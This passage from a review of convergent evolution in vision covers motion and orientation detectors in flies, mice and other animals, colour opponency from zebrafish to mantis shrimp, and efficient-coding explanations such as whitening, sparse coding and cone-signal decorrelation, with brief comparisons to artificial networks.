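The mouse does the same job in the retina with a very different cell, the starburst amacrine cell. Its branches radiate from the cell body, and each branch releases the most inhibitory transmitter when something moves outward along it. A ganglion cell (one of the retina's output neurons) that signals motion to the right receives most of its inhibition from branches pointing left, so leftward motion silences it. Mauss and colleagues consider the starburst cell's central role settled because experiments that killed these cells, switched them off or disrupted their development all supported it.

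The fly and mouse pathways stop being similar soon after the ON and OFF signals merge. According to the Max Planck Society's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision*, the mouse's merged signal still covers a small part of the visual field, and the brain then combines it with other information. The fly's merged signal covers a large part and has already reached neurons that can change the fly's course through its wing muscles.

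One of the three similarities, the difference in timing between inputs, is now less certain. Researchers had proposed that in the mouse this difference came from the bipolar cells, which carry signals from the photoreceptors to the starburst cells. In this proposal, slower types contact a starburst branch near its base and faster types contact it further out. Mauss and colleagues, who include Borst, report that a later reconstruction of the wiring cast doubt on this arrangement and that two sets of recordings found no difference in timing between the inputs. A computer simulation suggested that the branch's shape and electrical properties might be enough to make it direction-selective, with inhibition then strengthening the effect.

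The wiring also varies among mammals. In the mouse, the outer part of each starburst branch lacks excitatory inputs, whereas in the rabbit they cover the branch's whole length. The two species also receive inhibition at different places along the branch. In another simulation, both arrangements detected direction, and they may suit the different speeds at which images cross small and large eyes.

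Borst suggests that the circuit shared by flies and mammals is the best possible one, using the fewest cells and the least energy. This is an assumption, because the comparison did not test the circuit against alternatives. The differences between mouse and rabbit wiring make it hard to believe that one wiring diagram is best, although there could still be a single best strategy.

### Edges and their orientation

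Neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle are even more widespread. Researchers discovered them in the cat's primary visual cortex and soon afterwards in the retinas of pigeons and rabbits. *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates* (Antinucci and Hindges, 2018) also reports them in the retinas of macaques, cats, mice, turtles, goldfish and zebrafish.

A common index of orientation selectivity is the difference between a neuron's responses to its preferred orientation and to the perpendicular one, divided by their sum. A neuron that fires 30 times for a horizontal bar and 10 times for a vertical one scores (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. Since the index is continuous, the number of orientation detectors in a retina depends on the cutoff. Studies have classified 2% to 11% of the ganglion cells they examined in rabbits as orientation-selective, about 10% in zebrafish and 14.5%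 in mice. The figures for cats are higher, at 61% and 70%, probably because those studies counted any bias towards one orientation. Researchers have found cells for horizontal or vertical edges in all these species, but cells for oblique edges in only some of them.

Insects have orientation-selective neurons too. In *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla*, Spalthoff, Gerdes and Kurtz (2012) injected the second processing stage of the blowfly's visual system with a dye that reveals neural activity and showed the flies moving stripes. The response depended on the orientation of the stripes but hardly at all on which of two opposite directions they moved in. Each injection stained roughly 20 to 40 neurons, so a mixture of cells that prefer opposite directions could have produced the same result. But earlier recordings from single cells in this region had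 also found orientation-selective neurons.

A neuron can become orientation-selective in several simple ways. Some amacrine cells in the rabbit retina have branches that spread mainly along one line, so they collect light signals from a long, thin strip of the image and respond most to a bar lying along it. Antinucci and Hindges conclude that the cell's shape alone explains this preference. Other amacrine cells in the same retina have round branching patterns and get their preference from inhibition that is stronger from some sides than from others. Because orientation selectivity can arise so easily, finding it in both a fly and a fish is weaker evidence of a common design than the motion circuits are. It may be more useful for explaining why animals keep such neurons once they have them, which probably has to do with how efficiently oriented filters describe natural scenes.

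The vertebrate retinas in this list may also count as a single case, because pigeons, goldfish and rabbits could have inherited orientation selectivity from a common ancestor. All sighted vertebrates have the same retinal plan, with five classes of neurons in three layers.

### The missing third case

There are few truly separate cases. Dan-Eric Nilsson, a sensory biologist at Lund University, told The Transmitter that only three groups of animals regularly use vision to detect objects: vertebrates, arthropods (including insects and crustaceans) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Nearly all the recordings come from the first two.

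In cephalopods, such detectors would probably be in the optic lobe. In the cuttlefish, cells in the outer part of this lobe are arranged in columns, which *Neural Organization of the Optic Lobe Changes Steadily* compares to the columns in the mammalian visual cortex and the insect optic lobe. But similar anatomy doesn't show that the cells detect the same things. When Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021) wrote *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, nobody had mapped the visual circuits of any cephalopod, so they could only presume that these animals have an equivalent of the fly's motion detector.

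In *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe* (2023), Judit Pungor and colleagues reported neurons that respond to light or dark spots in a small part of the visual field, with neighbouring neurons covering neighbouring parts. Responses to dark spots emerged in the deeper layers, where neurons were also more selective for spot size. Cephalopods therefore have ON and OFF responses and a map of the visual field, as flies and mammals do. These are not edge or direction detectors, so the case for convergence on such detectors still depends mainly on comparing vertebrates with arthropods.

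### What the common ancestor could have passed on

The last common ancestor of flies, squid and mice probably had few cells for processing visual signals. Since it also had no image-forming eye, it would have had little use for large arrays of edge detectors. A crude motion detector is harder to rule out, because a delay-and-compare circuit needs only two receptors that point in different directions. The layered retina probably evolved in the vertebrate lineage, as insects and cephalopods do the equivalent processing in their optic lobes.

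Shared genes and cells weaken the claim that these detectors evolved entirely independently. All three groups detect light with opsins, proteins they inherited from a common ancestor. In the scenario that Gavriouchkina and colleagues favour, one ancestral type of neuron gave rise to the bipolar cells of vertebrates, the transmedullary cells of flies and some of the dopamine-producing cells in the squid's optic lobe. Bipolar cells supply the starburst cells with their input, and transmedullary cells supply T5 with its input and T4 with part of its input. If the scenario is right, the motion circuits of flies and mice may both get their input from descendants of the same type of neuron. By Gould's criterion, that would make them partly a case of parallelism.

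Other evidence from the squid points towards separate origins. When Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared gene activity across species, most neurons grouped with others from the same species, and few types matched between species. The squid's lens contains some proteins found only in cephalopods and others specific to a wider group of invertebrates. The shared gene *Pax6* was only faintly active in the squid's photoreceptors, and the standard set of eye-building genes was rarely active together. The *Pax6* data are weaker evidence than they may seem because they come from hatchlings and adults, and a gene could help build an eye in the embryo and then become almost inactive.

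Some evidence also suggests that the distinctive parts of both motion circuits are newer than the common ancestor. Shinomiya and colleagues argue that the fly's T4 and T5 cells descend from a single cell type that duplicated when one brain region split into two. T4 and T5 have similar shapes, use the same transmitter and each have four subtypes. Their precursors are also the only cells from their part of the developing optic lobe that switch on a gene called *atonal*. Crustaceans have counterparts of these cells, so the cells are probably older than insects. But if the duplication happened within the arthropod lineage, the fly did not inherit its separate ON and OFF motion cells from an ancestor it shared with the mouse.

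Yan and colleagues discovered that zebrafish also have starburst cells, a finding Yoshimatsu and Baden (2024) discuss in *New twists in the evolution of retinal direction selectivity*. This makes the cell type at least 400 million years old, since that is when the ancestors of zebrafish and mammals split. But the branches of the zebrafish cells were only weakly selective for direction, as was a second pair of similar cells that mammals seem to lack.

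Technical limits may explain the weak responses, since the recordings came from larvae with eyes less than 0.3 millimetres across. If the result holds, zebrafish detect direction mainly by some other means. The starburst shape may then have first evolved for another purpose, and mammals may have adapted the cell to detect direction long after their ancestors separated from those of flies. Or the fish may have lost an ability that mammals kept.

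Among vertebrates, birds and mammals show the same mixture of inherited parts and separate assembly. The nidopallium, a region of the bird forebrain, processes sights and sounds with circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex, although it lacks the cortex's six layers. Bosman and Aboitiz (2015), in *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, report that neurons with corresponding inputs and outputs in the two regions share some genetic markers. But the regions grow from different parts of the embryonic brain, and Bosman and Aboitiz take this as a sign that the larger structures converged.

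The evidence best supports the view that flies and mammals assembled their motion circuits separately, partly from inherited components. Inheriting similar parts does not by itself explain why both ended up with separate ON and OFF computations and detectors for four directions of motion. But the similarity could reflect either a single best description of the world or shared pressures, and this evidence can't distinguish them. Flies and mice track movement through the same physical world, and both do it with neurons that are slow and use a lot of energy.

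### The same detectors in different arrangements

In the primary visual cortex of cats and primates, neurons with the same preferred orientation form columns, and the preference changes smoothly from one column to the next. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* also lists ferrets and tree shrews as having these orientation maps. Rodents have orientation-selective neurons in the same part of the brain, but neurons that prefer different angles are mixed together, so an animal can have the detectors without the map.

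The maps can be very similar. They contain points called pinwheels, with the preferred orientations arranged around them like the spokes of a wheel. In *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex* (2010), Matthias Kaschube and colleagues measured the density of pinwheels in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, a group of small primates. These lineages separated more than 65 million years ago. In all three, a square with sides as long as the distance over which the map repeats contained, on average, close to 3.14 pinwheels. A model in which the map organises itself during development through interactions between distant neurons produces the same density.

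The three animals may have the same pinwheel density more because their brains develop in similar ways than because they have similar needs. If cortical neurons interact over long distances in all three, those interactions could produce the same density even if it does nothing for vision. Artificial networks with the same architecture could likewise share a regularity that comes from training but doesn't help them perform their task.

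Another problem is that a neuron's preferred orientation may not be fixed. Several groups had found orientation columns in the mouse's superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps direct eye and head movements, while others had found none. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*. They showed mice a pattern of moving stripes inside a circle or square and found columns only among the neurons that responded to the pattern's border.

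They then covered half of the pattern so that a new border crossed the area the neurons were responding to. With a vertical border, most of the neurons that were selective for orientation but not for direction responded best to horizontal stripes. When the border was horizontal, their preference shifted by about 90 degrees, to vertical stripes. Someone who tested them with only one of these patterns would have wrongly concluded that their preference was fixed. Comparisons between species, or between networks, risk the same error when they rely on each unit's response to a single set of test images.

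### Two kinds of eye in chitons

Chitons, molluscs with armoured backs, have eyes embedded in their shells. Varney, Speiser and colleagues reported in 2024 that two types of visual system each evolved twice in chitons. Two lineages have thousands of simple eyespots, and two others have hundreds of larger, more complex shell eyes. Axios' *Mollusk eyes point to fork in evolution's path* (2024) describes the shell eyes as the most recent camera-type eyes known to have evolved.

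The type of eye a chiton lineage evolved correlated with an older feature of its shell, the number of slits through which nerves pass into the body. Lineages with many slits evolved eyespots, and lineages with few evolved shell eyes. Biologists call this path dependence, because an earlier, apparently unrelated change limits what can evolve later. UC Santa Barbara's *Unraveling the Mystery of Chiton Visual Systems* adds that nobody knows what determines the number of slits.

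With only four origins, the match could be a coincidence. If each lineage had evolved one of the two eye types at random, the types would have lined up perfectly with the number of slits one time in eight. The explanation is still plausible, because nerves from more eyes need more ways into the body.

If it is right, evolution among chitons was repeatable, in that eyes evolved several times and the starting anatomy predicted which kind would appear. Powell and Mariscal's warning about sabre teeth applies here too, since someone who had studied only chitons with few slits might have concluded that shell eyes were the natural solution for any chiton. The comparison covers only the eyes, so it doesn't show whether the neurons behind the two types detect the same edges or movements.

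## What is shared and what differs in animal colour vision

A photoreceptor's response depends on how many photons its pigment absorbs. Wavelength affects the chance that the pigment absorbs a photon, but not the response to a photon once absorbed. A dim light that the pigment absorbs well can therefore cause the same response as a bright light that it absorbs poorly. For this reason, Thoreson and Dacey (2019), in *Diverse Cell Types, Circuits, and Mechanisms for Color Vision in the Vertebrate Retina*, conclude that a photoreceptor by itself gives no information about colour.

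A second type of receptor solves the problem. Suppose receptor A absorbs 20% of photons at 500 nanometres and 10% at 560, while receptor B absorbs 10% at 500 and 20% at 560.

| Light | Photons A absorbs | Photons B absorbs | A divided by B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 photons at 500 nm | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 2,000 photons at 560 nm | 200 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 photons at 500 nm | 400 | 200 | 2 |

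Receptor A responds identically to the first two lights, but the ratio A/B differs between them. The ratio stays the same when the light at 500 nanometres doubles in brightness. Neurons can get this ratio by subtraction, which is called colour opponency, if their signals grow with the logarithm of the light absorbed, because log A − log B = log(A/B).

Some physically different lights look the same to an animal, however many types of colour receptor it has. People have three types, and they can't distinguish the pure yellow of a rainbow from the right mixture of red and green (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014, *Evolution of neural computations*).

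Any animal that separates colour from brightness needs this comparison, just as any motion detector needs a delay. It is therefore more informative to ask where the comparison happens and which receptors it uses.

### Where the subtraction happens

Zebrafish have red, green, blue and ultraviolet cones, the photoreceptors used in daylight. In *Ancestral circuits for vertebrate color vision emerge at the first retinal synapse*, Yoshimatsu, Bartel and colleagues (2021) engineered larvae with a fluorescent calcium sensor in the cone terminals, where cones pass on their signals. They flashed lights of 14 colours at the living fish and watched the terminals under a microscope.

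The red and ultraviolet cones mostly responded as expected from their own pigments, but the green and blue cones did not. Their calcium fell at short wavelengths and rose at longer ones, switching at 523 nanometres in green cones and 483 in blue. Absorbing light can only lower a cone's calcium, so the rise had to come from other cones. This opponency disappeared when a drug stopped the cones from signalling to horizontal cells, which carry signals sideways across the retina. So in zebrafish, cone signals are subtracted from one another at the first synapse in the eye.

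Fruit flies also subtract one photoreceptor's signal from another's at the photoreceptor terminals. Their colour vision depends mainly on paired photoreceptors called R7 and R8. According to *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior*, fly photoreceptors release histamine, which inhibits the cells that receive it. R7 and R8 both have histamine receptors, so each can subtract its signal from the other's. An earlier calcium-imaging study detected no such opponency in the cell bodies, according to *The spectral sensitivity of Drosophila photoreceptors*. *Synaptic targets of photoreceptors specialized to detect color and skylight polarization in Drosophila* confirms with electron microscopy that the connections exist. It reports an average of 11.5 synapses from R7 onto each R8, and 10.3 in the other direction, in a stretch of the nerve fibres where earlier reconstructions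 had missed most of them.

Flies have a second mechanism, a neuron called Dm9 that spans many of the eye's units and feeds inhibition back to the photoreceptors, much as a horizontal cell does. *Horizontal-cell like Dm9 neurons in Drosophila* reports that either mechanism alone is enough to make R7 opponent, but R8 needs both.

Yoshimatsu and colleagues also compared their fish results with published fly recordings. They found that in both animals one receptor type mainly signals brightness and another signals colour almost independently of brightness. This division suits the statistics of natural light, though the match was looser in the fly. The two eyes evolved separately, and light raises the voltage inside a fly's photoreceptors but lowers it in a vertebrate's. Inherited wiring is therefore an unlikely explanation for the similarity, which leaves a best description or shared pressures.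 But these were the only two species with four colour receptors for which anyone had such measurements.

Primates do much of the comparison between cone types later in the retina. Their three cone types, usually called blue, green and red, are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. Recordings from macaques revealed ganglion cells that compare signals from blue cones with the sum of those from red and green cones. This subtraction happens mainly on the ganglion cells' branches, one synapse later than in zebrafish. Primate blue cones are also opponent at their terminals, because horizontal cells bring them signals from red and green cones.

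The comparison of red with green is less well understood, and Yoshimatsu and colleagues consider how the primate brain extracts this signal largely unsolved. It depends on midget ganglion cells, which are so small that each one near the centre of gaze draws on very few cones and almost inevitably favours red or green. Baden (2024) argues in *The vertebrate retina* that the cortex learns each cell's bias during infancy, which may be why babies take a few months to see this difference well. Fish, by contrast, have working colour circuits from the start.

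Even humans and macaques seem to differ in how their blue cones are wired. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, traced the wiring of a piece of human retina from 3,028 electron microscope sections. H1 horizontal cells largely avoid blue cones in macaques, but in the human sample they supplied 43% of the horizontal-cell contacts with blue cones. The human blue cones also had what appear to be electrical synapses with red and green cones, and these connections are rare or absent in other primates. The study did not record neural activity, so the effect on colour vision is still a prediction. Like the differences between mouse and rabbit motion circuits, these differences are evidence against a single best wiring diagram.

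### What vertebrates inherited

*Visual opponent mechanisms and spectral responses in non-primate vertebrates* lists 45 species of fish, from 23 families, in which researchers have described opponency. Vertebrates share a retinal plan, so these species should not be counted as 45 separate origins. Baden describes photoreceptors and horizontal cells as the most conserved parts of that plan (even a lamprey's red cones are homologous to ours), followed by bipolar cells and then the types of ganglion cell.

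The common ancestor of vertebrates had red, green, blue and ultraviolet cones, and probably horizontal cells that fed signals back to them. Colour opponency that depends on this feedback is therefore best counted as having evolved once, even if many fish species have it.

The primate circuits are harder to count. Human "green" cones evolved from the ancestral red cone, and human blue cones from the ancestral ultraviolet cone. Our ancestors lost the original green and blue cones, which are the strongly opponent ones in zebrafish. Yoshimatsu and colleagues therefore link the opponency of primate blue cones to the much weaker opponency of the fish's ultraviolet cones. The red-green comparison evolved more recently, though it uses midget cells, which have relatives in mice. Thoreson and Dacey similarly conclude that vertebrate colour circuits share some key features but did not develop from a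 single plan.

The later stages of colour vision also differ, despite shared ancestry. Mammals mostly send colour and brightness to the brain through separate cells. Seifert, Roberts and colleagues (2023) found in *Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels* that chicks combine them. Fast brightness signals appear in the responses to darkening, and slow colour signals appear mostly in the responses to brightening.

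The evidence points to two well-separated origins of colour opponency, in vertebrates and in insects, and a partly new one in primates. The first two might be less independent than they look. *Amacrine cells differentially balance zebrafish color circuits in the central and peripheral retina* estimates that opsins with different colour sensitivities appeared some 250 million years before any animal had sharp spatial vision. An early common ancestor could have compared two pigments in some simple way, although the differences in transmitters and wiring suggest that the present circuits evolved separately.

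### Receptor types gained and lost

Early placental mammals were mostly nocturnal and lost two of the four ancestral cone types. Most of their descendants still have only two. Old World monkeys and apes regained a third when the gene for the long-wavelength pigment duplicated and the copies diverged. Three amino acid changes can account for the difference in sensitivity between the red and green cones. Thoreson and Dacey cite estimates that a third cone type raises the number of colours an animal can distinguish from perhaps 10,000 to around a million.

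Howler monkeys of Central and South America acquired three-colour vision through a separate duplication of the same gene. Most other New World monkeys have one copy of the gene, which comes in several variants. Females that inherit two different variants can have three-colour vision, while males have two cone types. The two duplications are parallelism by Gould's criterion, because both started from the same inherited gene. They show that a third cone type evolves easily from this starting point and is worth keeping, but not that visual systems in general tend toward a three-colour code.

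A few marsupials also have three cone types, and the third may use a modified copy of the rod pigment, which is normally used to see in dim light. If so, they evolved three cone types through a different genetic change.

The existing circuits may be able to use a new receptor without being rebuilt. Researchers used a virus to add the human red-cone gene to the retina of an adult male squirrel monkey with two cone types, and its behaviour suggested that it had gained three-colour vision. Thoreson and Dacey mention that the added pigment would probably have been patchy, so the monkey might instead have detected differences in brightness between patches.

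Bees have three receptor types, most sensitive to ultraviolet, blue and green, and their pigments diversified separately from those of vertebrates. There is some evidence of opponency in the receptors themselves. *Color vision in insects* describes bee ultraviolet receptors that were excited by short wavelengths and inhibited by wavelengths above 420 nanometres, but only in a few recordings. People also have three receptor types, but theirs sample different parts of the spectrum, so having the same number doesn't mean that bees and people encode colour in the same way.

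Losses of cone types are at least as informative as gains. Whales descend from land mammals with two cone types and lost one after returning to the sea. Baden suggests this was probably because large animals need to see things at a distance, water removes most colour over a few metres, and little light reaches the depths where whales dive. The lineage that led to dolphins later became smaller and moved nearer the surface, where colour might have been useful again, but dolphins are still colour-blind. Many fish in similar waters have kept all four cone types.

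Shared pressures explain the original loss well. Shared ancestry better fits the contrast between dolphins and fish, which see colour differently even though their habitats overlap. We would expect neither the loss nor the contrast if visual systems were steadily approaching a common code.

Most octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have only one type of photoreceptor and appear to be colour-blind, even though they have sharp camera-type eyes and hunt by sight. Evidently, not every capable visual system acquires the ability to compare colours. Someone who believes there is a single best description could reply that these animals would still benefit from this ability, but would then have to explain why they have not evolved it in hundreds of millions of years.

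### Twelve receptors and poor discrimination

More receptor types don't always mean finer colour vision. Turtles have seven kinds of cone with different sensitivities, yet in behavioural tests they perform like animals with four. The extreme case is the mantis shrimp, a predatory reef crustacean. Some species have 12 types of colour receptor, covering wavelengths from 300 to 720 nanometres.

Thoen, How and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, tested how well these animals tell wavelengths apart. They trained each animal with food to attack one of two optical fibres showing different colours, then brought the colours closer together until it could no longer choose correctly (Yong, 2014, *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*). They trained four to seven animals on each of ten colours (Popular Science, *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve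 Been Told*). The mantis shrimp were up to 80% correct when the wavelengths were 50 to 100 nanometres apart, but their choices fell to about chance below 25 nanometres.

Their threshold was 15 to 25 nanometres, depending on the part of the spectrum. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system of stomatopod crustaceans* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) gives equivalent thresholds of 1 to 8 nanometres for people, 5 to 20 for honeybees, 3 to 20 for goldfish and from under 1 to 15 for butterflies.

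Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimp do not use opponency. They proposed that the animals instead scan an object and recognise its colour from which receptors respond. This would be fast and need little processing, which would suit an ambush hunter with a small brain.

Later experiments contradict part of that conclusion. If mantis shrimp relied only on the barcode, pale colours and greys should look alike to them, since both activate all the receptors in similar patterns. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) found that the animals could tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. Wang and Marshall then trained animals to pick a coloured target over two grey ones and tested them under light of the target's colour. Under red light, a red target and a grey one activate much the same few receptors, so telling them apart should require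 comparing signals between receptors.

Animals trained on red chose correctly 74% of the time under red light, and those trained on green 76% of the time under green light, where chance was 33%. Both groups did about as well as in daylight. The blue group dropped from 76% in daylight to 40% under its test light, which was not reliably better than chance, perhaps because blue and grey differed too little under that light. Only 20 of the 69 animals performed well enough in daylight to be included, four of them in the blue group.

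Wang and Marshall propose that mantis shrimp combine both methods. Four rows of the eye detect colour, and each row might compare a pair of receptors within its own part of the spectrum. In other crustaceans, the corresponding cells compare light of different polarisations, so mantis shrimp may have inherited this wiring and adapted it for colour. The idea also fits the 2014 results, in which discrimination was best at four points in the spectrum that line up with the four rows. The evidence is still behavioural, and recordings from the neurons that receive these signals would test the idea more directly.

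The mantis shrimp therefore no longer seems to be an exception to the rule that animals see colour by comparing signals from different receptors. It is still a serious problem for the view that better-equipped visual systems converge, because it has the most receptor types of any animal but distinguishes colours less finely than a bee. The view that visual systems converge because they face shared pressures explains this more easily, if speed matters more to a mantis shrimp than fine discrimination.

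Zaidi and colleagues saw another kind of convergence, between macaques and mantis shrimp. Some neurons in the macaque's temporal cortex respond to narrow ranges of colour, rather like the shrimp's photoreceptors. A simulation based on 279 of these neurons identified colours fairly accurately by taking the preferred colour of the most active cell. Monkeys could therefore read colour this way, though the simulation doesn't show that they do.

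### The same receptors for different purposes

The wavelengths that receptors detect often vary with the environment. Fruit fly receptors are tuned to shorter wavelengths than those of zebrafish, which fits the bluer light in air. Many freshwater fish use a form of the light-absorbing molecule that shifts their sensitivity towards red, and some change the proportion of this form with the seasons. These differences are systematic, as the shared-pressures view predicts, and there is no reason to expect them to shrink as vision improves.

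Receptor types can also serve purposes other than colour vision. *From water to land* suggests that the ancestral photoreceptors worked as separate channels, each supplying different information to different circuits, because water absorbs and scatters light differently at each wavelength. Zebrafish larvae, for example, eat tiny organisms that look bright in ultraviolet light. In *Fovea-like Photoreceptor Specializations Underlie Single UV Cone Driven Prey-Capture Behavior in Zebrafish*, Yoshimatsu, Schröder and colleagues (2020) found that the larvae may detect this prey with a single ultraviolet cone at a time, which requires no comparison between receptor types. The homologous cones in people are the blue ones, which mainly contribute to colour vision, so detectors with a common ancestor don't necessarily do the same job.

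## Why image statistics and limited resources favour these detectors

Animals and artificial networks have no genes or cells in common, yet both have edge detectors and opponent colour channels. One explanation is efficient coding, the theory that sensory neurons carry as much useful information as they can within limits set by noise, energy and cell number. The theory predicts which detectors should appear for a given limit and the statistics of natural images, so researchers can test it by changing the limit.

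### Removing what neighbouring pixels share

A code is redundant if it uses more symbols than its messages need. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, gives the example of an imaginary genome whose four letters occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that uses two binary digits for every letter takes 2 bits per letter. If the most common letter instead gets one digit, the second most common gets two digits, and the other two letters get three digits each, the average falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. No code based only on these probabilities can do better, so 12.5% of the original code was redundant.

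Images are redundant because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. A neuron that signalled the brightness at one point would mostly duplicate its neighbours' signals. It can avoid this by subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding points. In a row of pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, subtracting from each inner pixel the average of its two neighbours gives 0, −5, 5, 0, so the neurons respond only where the brightness changes. Such a filter has a centre-surround receptive field, with excitation in the middle and inhibition around it or the reverse, as do many ganglion cells in the retina.

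The shape of the filter follows from a regularity in natural scenes. Any image is a sum of striped waves, from coarse to fine. In natural scenes, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of visual angle. If neighbouring pixels were uncorrelated, all frequencies would be equally strong, so removing the correlations means amplifying each wave in proportion to its frequency. Engineers call this whitening.

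Whitening also amplifies noise. Suppose a coarse wave has strength 1, a wave ten times finer has strength 0.1, and noise adds 0.05 to each. Amplifying the finer wave tenfold brings its strength to 1 but raises its noise to 0.5. The best filter therefore amplifies fine detail only until noise dominates, and suppresses anything finer. In dim light, noise from the random arrival of photons matters more, so the filter should stop subtracting neighbouring signals and start averaging them. Ganglion cells make this change as the retina adapts to the dark.

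Atick compared the predicted filters with measurements of how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths. Once he had fixed a few constants, the predictions fitted the data reasonably well over a wide range of light levels without further adjustment. The most efficient code therefore depends on how much light there is, even for a single eye.

### From decorrelation to oriented edges

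A round centre-surround filter has no preferred orientation, so orientation preference needs another explanation. Principal component analysis, a standard way to remove correlations, finds patterns at right angles to one another that account for as much of the variance as possible. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to small patches of natural images. The resulting patterns spread across the whole patch, and most looked nothing like the receptive field of any known cortical neuron.

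The method fails because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine how strong each wave is but not where its stripes lie. An edge is a place where waves of many frequencies line up, so pairwise correlations can't reveal it. Olshausen and Field report that shifting the waves at random while keeping their strengths destroys the edges but leaves the components looking identical. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, found that the statistics of woodland scenes are far from a bell curve, even after local linear filtering. Images therefore keep much of their structure after decorrelation.

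Olshausen and Field added the demand that the code be sparse, meaning that only a few of its many units are active for any one image. The idea is that an image patch contains only a few of the many edges and lines that it could contain. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they give the quantity to be minimised as

*E* = Σ [ *I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) ]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*ᵢ)

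Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the patch at each pixel. Each *φ*ᵢ is a pattern the system learns, and *a*ᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the current patch. The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels, so it penalises lost information. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets how much weight sparseness gets relative to accuracy. Dividing by *σ*ᵢ, the typical size of *a*ᵢ, stops the system from avoiding the penalty by making all the patterns stronger and all the amounts smaller.

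The function *S* has to give a lower penalty to a few large activities than to many small ones. One choice is *S*(*x*) = log(1 + *x*²). If two units are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 × log 2, or 1.39. If one unit is active at strength 1.41 and the other is inactive, the total squared activity is the same but the penalty is log 3, or 1.10. Olshausen and Field tried two other functions with this property and got similar results.

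Training alternates between two steps. The system first holds the patterns fixed and finds the amounts that minimise *E* for each patch. It then adjusts each pattern slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from ten photographs of the American Northwest that they had largely whitened beforehand. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were small striped areas with a definite orientation, much like Gabor filters. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the corresponding cells in the visual cortex.

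The patterns this method learns depend on the images it is trained on. When Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made from a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used images made from a few full-width gratings, it learned gratings. The oriented patches therefore reflect the structure of natural images as well as the sparseness requirement. Sparse autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct their input accurately from a few active features, but their input is a network's activations. These tests therefore give some reason to expect them to find real features when the activations are sparse combinations of features.

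It is less clear that animals have oriented neurons *because* these neurons reduce redundancy. Estimates of how much redundancy they remove vary widely, and one is as low as 3%. A sparse code might still be useful for other reasons, and Olshausen and Field expected it to make later processing easier because its units are closer to independent.

### Splitting brightness from colour

Signals from different types of photoreceptor are redundant too, because a brighter light usually stimulates all of them more. Suppose two receptor signals, *r*₁ and *r*₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The redundancy disappears if later neurons carry these combinations instead:

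sum = (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√2  and  difference = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√2

The variance of the sum is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and that of the difference is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The total is still 2, so the sum channel has 95% of the variance and the difference channel 5%. The two channels are uncorrelated, because their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *r*₁ and *r*₂, which are equal. The sum channel mostly carries brightness and the difference channel mostly carries colour. Changing the correlation would change only the percentages, so any two correlated receptors with equal variance lead to the same opponent channel.

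Buchsbaum and Gottschalk did the corresponding calculation for the three human cone types in 1983, using model stimuli. They found one channel for brightness and two opponent channels, one comparing blue with yellow and the other red with green. Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao repeated the calculation with real scenes in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (1998). They photographed 12 scenes, mostly of foliage, around Baltimore and Brisbane, taking 43 images of each at different wavelengths. They then calculated how strongly each of 196,608 pixels would stimulate the long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S), and took the logarithms of these responses.

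| Channel | Combination of cone signals | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | (L + M + S)/√3 | 0.353 | 95.8% |
| Yellow against blue | (L + M − 2S)/√6 | 0.0732 | 4.1% |
| Red against green | (L − M)/√2 | 0.00745 | 0.04% |

When Ruderman and colleagues analysed blocks of 3 by 3 pixels instead of single pixels, the channels barely mixed, although the method allowed mixing.

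To test whether the result depended on natural scenes, they replaced the scenes with imaginary light whose strength varied independently at every wavelength. They got similar channels, though with quite different shares of the variance. The overlap between the cones' sensitivities is therefore enough to produce opponency. If animals in very different environments all have opponent neurons, this may show only that they have receptors with overlapping sensitivities and remove the redundancy.

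Decorrelation alone doesn't determine these three channels. Ruderman and colleagues also required the channels to be at right angles, and without that restriction many other sets would be uncorrelated too. They do not claim that the visual system performs this calculation. Variance is a poor guide to usefulness. The red-green channel has less than a two-thousandth of the variance, but Ruderman and colleagues suggest that its small signals may be very important to primates searching for food.

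Retinas differ in how they combine the separation of colours with the separation of neighbouring points. Atick describes common ganglion cells in primates, which might be excited by red in the centre and inhibited by green around it. He compares them with goldfish cells that compare red with green at every point and reverse the comparison in the surround. He attributes such differences to the animals' visual environments, as the shared-pressures view would predict.

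### Narrowing the optic nerve

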